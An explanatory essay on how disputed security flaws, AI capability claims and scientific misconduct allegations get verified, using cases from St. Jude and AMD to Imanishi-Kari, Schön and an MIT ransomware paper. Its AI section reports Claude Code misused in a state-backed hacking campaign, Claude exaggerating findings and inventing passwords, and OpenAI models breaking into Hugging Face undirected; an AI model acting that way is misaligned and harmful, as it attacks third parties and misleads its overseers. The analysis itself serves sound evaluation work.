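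The confirmation established that the devices had security flaws, but it did not answer the Michigan group's criticism of the demonstration. It also gave little support to Muddy Waters's claims about severity. CISA judged that an attack would require a high level of skill. Health Data Management's *FDA finds St. Jude Medical cardiac devices can be hacked* reports that the FDA knew of no harm to patients and thought the devices' health benefits outweighed the risk. The predicted loss of revenue did not happen, and Abbott completed its planned purchase of St. Jude that month.

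Even so, the flaws were serious enough to need more than one repair. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* describes an August 2017 update to the pacemakers themselves that required authorization from any device trying to communicate with them. The FDA classified the update as a recall.

MedSec and Muddy Waters plainly wanted to profit, but MedSec also had some reason to distrust St. Jude. In April 2017 the FDA criticised St. Jude for failing to take proper account of an outside security assessment the company had commissioned in 2014. Whatever the motive, patients spent more than four months knowing that someone might be able to attack their implants, with no fix to install. Under CERT/CC's usual 45-day deadline, counted from August, the public would also have heard before the January fix was ready, but St. Jude would have had those 45 days to work on it first.

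### AMD's day of notice

On 13 March 2018 CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli company, announced 13 flaws in AMD's processors and their supporting chips (AnandTech, *Security Researchers Publish Ryzen Flaws, Gave AMD 24 hours Prior Notice*). CTS Labs disclosed that it might have an economic interest in the share prices of companies it wrote about. The same day, Viceroy Research, a short seller, published a report arguing that AMD's shares were worthless.

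In a statement quoted by TechTarget, AMD complained that it had not had a reasonable amount of time to investigate. Outsiders could not check the findings either, because CTS Labs had removed the technical details from its public report. But CTS Labs had prepared for this by hiring Trail of Bits, the security company that later forged Google's zero-knowledge proof, to review the findings before publication.

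Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirmed that the demonstration code worked on the hardware the firm had tested. It disclosed that CTS Labs had paid the firm's standard rates, and said the firm had advised CTS Labs to disclose the flaws through a coordinator. Check Point Research, which was not paid, checked two of the flaws and also found them real, though it called the way CTS Labs had published the findings "very irresponsible". AMD itself confirmed the flaws about a week after the announcement.

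These confirmations were narrower than CTS Labs implied. In AnandTech's *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs*, a company representative said that Trail of Bits had "verified every single claim". But CTS Labs itself said it had only inferred from the code that two of its attacks would work on some AMD processors, and had not attempted a third attack. A demonstration on one kind of processor is strong evidence about that kind but weaker evidence about related kinds.

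People disagreed about how severe the AMD flaws were because every attack required administrator rights, which normally give someone control of the computer anyway. Dark Reading's *AMD Processor Flaws Real, But Limited* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, mocking the idea that installing malicious firmware might cause a security problem. SecurityWeek reports that another researcher called the findings over-hyped.

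Trail of Bits gave the best account of both sides. It saw no immediate risk for most users, because building usable attack tools would take more effort than most attackers could manage. But it also explained that attackers who already had administrator rights could use the flaws to hide where security software can't detect them, survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system, and defeat protections designed to keep secrets even from an administrator. The flaws could therefore matter a good deal to a company that relied on those protections but very little to a home user.

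This is the same question as uplift for AI models. Neither confirming that the flaws existed nor knowing who had paid for the research answered it. Trail of Bits' judgement was credible partly because some of it favoured its client's critics. AMD could run the demonstration code itself, so it did not have to rely on anyone's credibility.

In an open letter, *Response to the amdflaws publication*, CTS Labs' technical chief, Luk-Zilberman, defended the short notice and argued for telling the vendor and the public about a flaw at the same time, while withholding the technical details until a fix exists. That would stop a vendor from concealing the flaw. But users would learn of a danger they could neither check nor repair, much as the public did when Anthropic and OpenAI announced unnamed weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026.

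### How a model's capability differs from a software flaw

A demonstration quickly settled whether the AMD flaws existed because the same program should do the same thing on the same hardware, but a model's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. In UK AISI's tests, for example, Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated network in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, another evaluator who tried five times would have about a one in six chance of seeing no successes (0.7^5 = 0.17). That evaluator could honestly report being unable to reproduce the result, even with the same harness.

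Security's reliance on demonstrations suits the claim that a model can do a task at all, but not claims about reliability or uplift.

The CVE catalogue's definition of a vulnerability also excludes most dangerous capabilities. It requires a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy. A model that writes a working attack for its user may have no such weakness and may simply be good at programming. The rules forbid anyone to refuse a CVE number solely because a product uses AI, so an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page could qualify. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because the rules generally exclude ways around "inherently imperfect" defences, and a developer could argue that a model's refusals are inherently imperfect.

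A software vendor can use the 45 days before publication to repair the flaw, but an AI developer usually can't remove a model's hacking ability without damaging its ordinary programming ability. The developer can add filters or restrict access, but not once people have downloaded the weights. The model's potential targets are often best able to act, which was the reasoning behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing. But a warning to many organisations is harder to keep secret than a report to one vendor. For biological weapons, there may be no comparable flaw to repair.

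In computer security, a vendor's admission also counts as strong evidence. The CVE rules advise other organisations to agree when a vendor concludes that its own product has a vulnerability. This is sensible because such an admission normally embarrasses the vendor. But an AI developer may benefit from admitting that its model is dangerous, so its admission needs checking in a way that AMD's did not.

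### Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. This evidence of a dangerous capability came from real use, so no one could dismiss it by saying that a benchmark was too easy.

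Security companies that report an attack normally publish indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' internet addresses and the hashes of their files. Other organisations can search their own records for these to check the report and find out whether the same group attacked them. Anthropic published none, and several security experts objected that its account gave defenders nothing to check or act on.

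The objection was fair. Anthropic first described thousands of requests per second, but within a day had to correct this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders had no evidence that would have revealed the mistake. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells models for defence and recommended that security teams use AI.

Some of what Anthropic disclosed went against its interest. It admitted that attackers had misused its product, and that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that did not work. Anthropic also said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities, so some people outside the company could contradict its account.

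Indicators of compromise would have helped show that the attacks took place and who was behind them. They would not have shown that Claude did most of the work, because a server records much the same traces whether a person or a model types the commands. The evidence for that claim was in Anthropic's conversation records. An independent reviewer could have read a sample of them and reported how often people intervened, without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

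The reviewer would also have had to say what the 80–90% figure measured, because it means little without a unit. Suppose a model issues 1,000 commands and a person makes six decisions, including which organisations to attack and what to steal. If each command and each decision counts equally, the model has done over 99% of the work, but the attack may still have depended on the person.

OpenAI's models later broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to, so by July 2026 there was little doubt that AI agents could run an attack lasting several days. That makes Anthropic's account more believable, but it cannot establish what Claude did in 2025, when the model was different and human attackers were in charge.

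### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI systems

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a disclosure system for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which brought together specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy. They recommended three changes:

- Researchers should use a standard form for reporting AI flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that developers can reproduce and sort the reports more easily.
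- Developers should run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, with legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.
- Developers and others should build a shared system for sending each report to everyone it may affect.

Sharing vulnerability reports matters because the same flaw can affect many AI systems. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its rivals' models and on products other firms built with them. A researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed. But wider sharing makes leaks more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a report, sending it to 20 recipients gives about a one-in-three chance of a leak (1 − 0.98^20). A coordinator could reduce this risk by sending most recipients a warning and giving the working attack only to those who need it to fix the flaw.

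The proposal suits jailbreaks, leaks of private data and agent hijacking better than disputes about capability. With a jailbreak, the developer can run the reported prompt and then try to block it. A report that a model can help make a weapon would also need evidence of uplift and test details like those the STREAM standard requires. The proposal would help outsiders whom no developer had invited, whereas standards such as AEF-1 cover commissioned evaluations.

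A public record with a "disputed" tag could still be useful for capability claims. It could list the exact model, the accuser's observations, the developer's response and the further test that would decide between them. With such a record, readers of AISLE's and Anthropic's posts about Mythos would have seen much sooner that the two companies mostly agreed about exploits. The record would have to appear quickly, however. MITRE took more than four months to rule on a single bug in curl, and a newer model might replace the disputed one in that time.

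## Scientific misconduct and honest disagreement: how science decides

Scientists who doubt a published result may need months to repeat the experiment, whereas someone who doubts a reported software flaw can often just run the code. If the scientists can't reproduce the result, they still don't know whether the first team was unlucky, careless or dishonest. Science has a formal procedure for accusations of dishonesty and much looser arrangements for ordinary disagreement. Most disputes about AI capabilities are ordinary disagreements. In 2024, for instance, Meta and Google both reported real scores but disagreed about what the scores meant.

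### The American misconduct procedure

The most detailed American misconduct procedure covers biomedical and behavioural research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised it in 2024, the first major update since 2005. Institutions must apply the new rule to allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026 (Mohseni, 2026, *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct*).

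HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication is making up data. Falsification is manipulating an experiment, or changing or leaving out data, so that the record misrepresents the research. The definition excludes "honest error or differences of opinion". A finding of misconduct requires all of the following:

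- The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community.
- The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Acting recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.
- A preponderance of the evidence supports the allegation, so it is more likely true than not.

The last requirement sets the threshold at 50%, which makes sense if condemning an honest researcher is about as bad as clearing a dishonest one. The institution or HHS bears the burden of proof. Researchers who claim honest error have to support that claim, but whoever decides the case must also weigh credible evidence of honest error when judging whether the institution or HHS has proved misconduct.

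| Stage | Who acts | What they decide | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The institution's research integrity officer or another official | Whether the allegation is specific, credible and covered by the rule | None, but must be prompt |
| Inquiry | An official or a committee | Whether the allegation may have substance | 90 days, or longer with stated reasons |
| Investigation | A committee, then a deciding official | Whether misconduct occurred | 180 days, unless extended |
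| Federal review | HHS's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) | Whether to close the case, settle it or make a federal finding | None |
| Appeal | An administrative law judge, then possibly the assistant secretary for health | Whether ORI's findings are reasonable and free of material error | 30 days to appeal |

The institution must secure the research records, if possible by the time it tells the researcher about the allegation, and keep them for seven years after the case ends. If a researcher intentionally or knowingly destroys records after learning of an allegation, that counts as evidence of misconduct. So does claiming to have records but refusing to hand them over. The rule does not extend this to a researcher who never kept good notes, though HHS left decision-makers free to draw unfavourable conclusions in other circumstances.

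The researcher's own employer therefore judges the case first, and it may have grants and a reputation to protect. To limit this problem, the rule excludes people with unresolved conflicts of interest and requires the deciding official and the research integrity officer to be different people. The institution must also send its record to ORI, which can reach its own finding. OpenAI's framework had no comparable outside check when the company decided what safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed.

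On appeal, the judge reads the written record and holds no hearing on the evidence. Neither side can add to the record. HHS had proposed limited hearings for cases with a genuine dispute about the facts, but dropped the idea after a commenter called them unnecessary. The best-known case under the old system suggests that dropping the hearings was a mistake.

### The Imanishi-Kari appeal

In 1986 the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four colleagues published a paper in the journal *Cell*. They reported that inserting an antibody gene from one strain of mouse into another changed the range of antibodies the second strain produced. Margot O'Toole, a researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, then found 17 notebook pages that seemed inconsistent with the paper.

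O'Toole did not at first think it was fraud. Immunologists at Tufts and MIT looked into her concerns and found no misconduct, and in 1989 a panel of three scientists assisting the NIH found errors but no fraud. But a congressional subcommittee held hearings on the paper and asked the Secret Service to examine the notebooks, and the NIH reopened its investigation. In October 1994 ORI charged Imanishi-Kari with intentional fabrication and falsification and recommended barring her from federal grants and contracts for ten years, according to HHS's *Departmental Appeals Board Rules on Misconduct Case* (1996).

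Imanishi-Kari appealed to a panel of two members of the department's appeals board and an independent scientist. According to ORI's explanation of such hearings, the panel made its own decision and did not review whether ORI's findings had been reasonable. The hearing, which began in June 1995 and took 28 days, gave her the first chance to cross-examine the witnesses against her. A year later the panel cleared her of every charge.

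The Departmental Appeals Board's *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996) shows how statistical evidence of misconduct weakened under questioning. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) had relied partly on statisticians who thought some of the numbers did not vary as real measurements should. One of them testified that he would not conclude from the statistics alone that anyone had made up the data. The panel also found that ORI's assumption of randomness held only under conditions that nobody could reasonably expect in these experiments. The unquestioned data that ORI used for comparison came from experiments that were too different from the ones in question.

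The Secret Service's evidence had a similar weakness. Its examiners had studied inks, paper and printouts to work out when Imanishi-Kari made each page. She had organised the data over many months and put the notebook together later, but the examiners believed it was supposed to be a chronological record, written as the experiments happened, so they treated departures from that order as suspicious. They had apparently taken this assumption from a letter by her former lawyer, who had gone on to explain that the handwritten entries came after the experiments.

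One examiner conceded that no single test proved fabrication but argued that the results together did. The panel replied that a series of insignificant tests does not necessarily become significant when added up. Weak evidence can add up, though. Four independent clues, each twice as likely if the data are fabricated as if they are genuine, multiply the odds of fabrication by 16. But if all four depend on the same mistaken belief about how the notebook was made, correcting that belief can remove them all.

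ORI also struggled to explain why Imanishi-Kari would have faked this particular data, most of which never appeared in the paper. An expert called by ORI said that people who fake experiments usually produce results that are too neat, while many of the suspicious pages contained conflicting or bizarre results. Imanishi-Kari had also hired O'Toole to extend the research, which would have been odd if she were hiding fraud.

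The panel ruled only that ORI had not met its burden of proof. It called the paper "rife with errors of all sorts" and did not claim that a hearing could rule out all possibility of wrongdoing. In *Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*, a letter critical of the outcome, Ehrlich pointed out that two of the three panel members were lawyers from the department. Much of the case depended on whether the experts' assumptions were true, which lawyers are trained to test, so this objection is less serious than it would be if the case had depended on immunology.

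Under the 2024 rule, Imanishi-Kari could have sent ORI a reply from her own statistician and met its staff, and the judge would have seen the reply and a transcript of the meeting. But she could not have questioned ORI's experts before the judge, who would have asked only whether ORI's conclusion was reasonable. A conclusion can look reasonable on paper because nobody has questioned the people who reached it about their assumptions. The new procedure should be faster than her appeal, which took 19 months, but a short hearing limited to the disputed facts would have kept much of that speed.

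### Schön's duplicated curves

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, published a series of apparent breakthroughs in electronics and superconductivity. Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct* reports that managers knew of some problems with his work in autumn 2001 but blamed them on sloppiness and poor record-keeping. The following spring they learned that similar-looking figures appeared in several papers. In May 2002 Bell Labs asked Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University to lead an investigation.

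The committee was mostly independent. Of its five members, one worked at Bell Labs and another at a company spun off from Lucent, Bell Labs' parent. Physics Today's *Bell Labs convenes committee to investigate questions of scientific misconduct* reports that Beasley defended including insiders, saying they could help the others understand the institution. The committee used the federal misconduct policy as a guide, although it did not technically apply to research without federal funding.

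The committee investigating Schön couldn't test his claims directly. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, found that he had not kept proper laboratory records and had deleted almost all his raw data, reportedly because his old computer lacked memory. No working devices remained, and important equipment no longer produced the exceptional results it once had. None of his co-authors had witnessed the most significant measurements.

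But electronic drafts of many of the papers still contained the processed data behind the graphs, so the committee could compare the numbers. It found the same curves, or parts of curves, representing different materials or devices. In one figure about superconductivity in the plastic polythiophene, identical curves appeared several times.

Identical curves are such strong evidence because real measurements contain random noise. Suppose noise makes the last digit of each reading equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Two separate measurements would then match in the last digit of 50 successive readings about once in 10^50 attempts. Unlike the statistical argument in the Imanishi-Kari case, this one needs almost no assumptions about the experiment except that noise does not repeat.

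Schön said that he might have substituted whole sets of data by honest mistake. Beasley and colleagues answered that the mistakes recurred too often, and that he had at the very least shown "reckless disregard for the sanctity of data". He also admitted copying single curves and using mathematical functions in place of measurements, but said he did so to illustrate more convincingly what he had observed. This did not excuse him, because a researcher who presents calculated numbers as measurements misrepresents the evidence even if the effect is real.

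The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. Of the other eight, two had no clear connection to a publication, and six were troubling but lacked compelling evidence. The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct, though it could not decide whether one of them had taken enough responsibility for checking the work. Schön disputed several of the findings but wrote, according to CBS News, that he had "made various mistakes" that he deeply regretted.

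Without the missing records, Schön could not defend himself, although their absence did not prove that he had invented data. A raw data file might have shown that a suspicious curve came from a real measurement. Imanishi-Kari's notebooks were messy, but she had kept them, and they helped to clear her. An AI developer that deletes the transcripts of a disputed evaluation will similarly be unable to defend itself, whether or not it did anything wrong.

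### Nature's visit to Benveniste

In June 1988 *Nature* published a paper by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste and colleagues that seemed to contradict basic chemistry. They reported that an antibody solution still affected human white blood cells after they had diluted it until no antibody was left. The most extreme dilution was by a factor of 10^120, so even if the original tube had contained 6 × 10^23 antibody molecules, the chance that one remained would have been less than one in 10^96. If true, the result would have strongly supported homeopathy.

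John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, published the paper on the condition that Benveniste let a team chosen by the journal watch him repeat the work. Maddox went himself, with the magician James Randi and Walter Stewart, an NIH scientist who had also pursued the Imanishi-Kari case. When the laboratory's staff knew which tubes contained the diluted antibody, they again reported the effect. The visitors then coded the tubes so that nobody counting cells knew what was in them. The effect disappeared in three experiments run this way.

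The visitors noticed that repeated counts of the same sample agreed more closely than they should have, another sign that expectations had influenced the counting. If a sample gives an average count of 100 cells, chance alone typically makes two counts differ by about 14, the square root of 100 + 100. Counts that are regularly closer suggest that the first count influenced the person making the second. The team also objected that a homeopathic company paid the salaries of two of the authors. It concluded that the laboratory had fooled itself, but did not accuse Benveniste of fraud.

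Benveniste replied in *Nature* that the visit had been a witch-hunt, and some of his complaints were reasonable. None of the visitors was a specialist in his field, they stayed less than a week, and they disrupted the laboratory. Three blinded experiments are few, since an effect that appeared in only half of all attempts would fail to appear three times in a row one time in eight. Maddox had also accepted the paper, chosen the investigators, joined them, and published their verdict in his own journal.

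The visit still produced useful evidence, because the same people had reported the effect with the same equipment only days before. Benveniste therefore could not easily blame the negative result on an incompetent repeat, which is the usual explanation in an experimenter's regress. The investigation would have been more convincing if the investigators had had no connection to *Nature* and had fixed the number of blinded runs in advance. In 1993 researchers at University College London published their own blinded experiments in *Nature* and found no effect of the kind Benveniste had reported. This was better evidence than the visit because different people had done the work.

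### Agreeing on the test beforehand

An adversarial collaboration, a term the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised, is meant to prevent disputes like Benveniste's by involving both sides before anyone knows the result. The opponents design an experiment together, often with a neutral party in charge. They write down what each side predicts and agree on which results would count against it. Then neutral researchers, or both sides together, collect and analyse the data.

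A large example is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature* in April 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the front of the brain is important in this process. In integrated information theory, consciousness is the way a network's parts form a unified whole, which the theory's supporters expect to find mainly towards the back of the brain.

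Supporters of both theories worked with a neutral group to agree on the experiment, the predictions and their interpretation, and registered them in advance. The researchers showed 256 people images such as faces, objects and letters for different lengths of time and measured their brain activity with three methods. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as the image was visible. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image appeared and another when it disappeared.

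Each theory was partly right. Activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the image, as integrated information theory predicted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation that the theory required. The front of the brain carried some information about the images, as workspace theory predicted, but less than expected, and it generally did not show a second burst of activity when an image disappeared.

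Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory argued that the electrodes had covered too little of the brain to detect the synchronisation reliably. Supporters of workspace theory questioned whether viewers had been conscious of the image's disappearance in the way the theory's prediction assumed. Researchers also continued to dispute whether integrated information theory is scientific at all. After the first results came out in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. The experiment could not settle that question because critics doubted that the predictions it tested, which supporters had agreed to make, followed from the core of the theory.

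The opponents could have gone further by agreeing beforehand on how much a failed prediction should matter. Suppose a theory's supporters say that a result has a 90% chance of appearing if their theory is true and a 50% chance if it is false. If the result fails to appear, the odds that the theory is true should fall to a fifth of what they were (0.1 / 0.5). If the supporters decide afterwards that the first figure was really 60%, the odds fall only to four-fifths (0.4 / 0.5). They could still revise figures they had written down in advance, but everyone would see the change.

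The consciousness project took years, far too long for a dispute about an AI model that its developer may soon replace. A smaller version could be quick. AISLE and Anthropic could have agreed before testing on the code their systems would search, a budget, and how many false alarms would count as failure. They would still have needed someone else to run the search, because each had a product to sell.

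### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more formal institution for scientific disputes that affected government decisions. A presidential advisory task force worked out a detailed version in 1976. The press called the proposed institution the science court.

The court would have considered only questions of fact. An advocate for each side would have listed the factual claims that mattered to the case, and the other side could have accepted or challenged each one. If the advocates could not agree on the wording of a claim, they would have argued about it in public and cross-examined each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would then have published its findings and left the policy decision to the government.

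The task force recommended a trial run, but the government never set up a permanent court. The main objection was that facts and values are hard to separate. Even if judges rule only on facts, somebody has to choose which facts matter and how strong the proof must be. Critics also feared that politicians would treat a verdict as final even though scientists might revise it a year later. They worried too that clever advocates would win by hiding the weak points of their case.

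An attempt to hold a science court in Minnesota showed how hard the first objection was to overcome. In the late 1970s, farmers were protesting against a high-voltage power line, and Governor Rudy Perpich suggested a science court to examine its health effects. The protesters also wanted the court to consider whether the line was needed. The parties never agreed on what the court should decide, and it never met.

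A science court would have the same trouble with a question like "Is this model dangerous?", because the answer depends on which attackers matter and how much risk is acceptable. It could do better with narrower questions. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, judges could have examined how long the model could work without human direction, but not how much risk OpenAI should have accepted. The Imanishi-Kari hearing worked much as Kantrowitz intended, with experts facing questions in front of judges who had no part in the dispute. It had the advantage of a specific charge and a clear rule about who had to prove it.

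### The MIT Sloan ransomware paper

In 2025 MIT's Sloan School of Management had to deal with a disputed claim about AI that went through none of these procedures. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper dated April, claimed in its subtitle that 80% of ransomware attacks were "AI-driven". Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors worked at MIT and the other two at Safe Security, a company that sells AI security products.

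The figure came from an analysis of about 2,800 attacks. The text was more cautious than the subtitle. It said that 80.83% of the attacks in 2024 were "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", according to *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. This means that the attackers used AI, but not necessarily in each attack. MIT Sloan soon dropped this distinction in a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", as did Sivesind (2025), who wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the attacks.

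The share of attacks carried out by groups that use AI can be much larger than the share of attacks in which AI was used. Suppose ten gangs carry out 100 attacks each, and eight of the gangs have each used a chatbot once, to translate a ransom note. All 800 attacks by those eight gangs, 80% of the total, are the work of "threat actors utilizing AI". But AI played a part in only eight attacks, or 0.8%.

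Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, objected to this definition and said the paper never explained how it determined that a gang used AI. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, wrote that the paper claimed, without evidence, that almost every major ransomware group used AI, including some he monitored himself. He said it also listed Emotet, malware that had been inactive for years, and cited US government reports as evidence of AI use although those reports did not mention AI.

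Beaumont also alleged a conflict of interest. He said that Siegel and other MIT academics sat on Safe Security's advisory board, that the paper did not disclose this, and that the company used the paper to promote its product. The title page showed that two authors worked for Safe Security, but not that the MIT authors might also have ties to it. An undisclosed tie would be a reason to distrust the paper, but the missing evidence was a more serious fault, regardless of anyone's commercial interest.

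After the criticism spread, MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, gave the blog post a more neutral title about the role of AI in cyberattacks. The school decided the matter itself and seems to have published no procedure, findings or list of errors. Critics had made their case on social media and personal websites, and the authors do not seem to have answered the main objections in public.

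Withdrawing the paper was right, because such a specific claim needs evidence readers can check. But the withdrawal is not a finding of misconduct. The HHS rule covers only biomedical and behavioural research connected to Public Health Service funding, so it probably did not apply. Even under its definition, a misleading way of counting could be an honest error. Citing reports for something they did not contain would be more serious, but an investigator would still have to establish whether the authors did so knowingly or recklessly.

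The critics did not prove that the true figure was close to zero either. Beaumont wrote that companies responding to attacks usually trace them to stolen passwords or devices without security updates, according to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. This is good evidence that attackers did not need AI to get in. It is weaker evidence about whether they used AI to write their software or messages, because such use may leave no trace on the victim's machines. His statement that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" was therefore stronger than his evidence supported.

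An adversarial collaboration could have tested the paper's claim with little work. The authors and their critics would first have agreed on what counts as using AI in an attack, then picked 30 of the 2,800 attacks at random and examined the evidence for each. If the 80% figure was right and AI use left evidence, they would have found that evidence in about 24 cases. If they had found none in any of the 30, the share of attacks with such evidence would almost certainly have been below 10%. The authors could then have argued that AI use often leaves no evidence, but they would have had to explain how they had detected it in more than 2,200 attacks.
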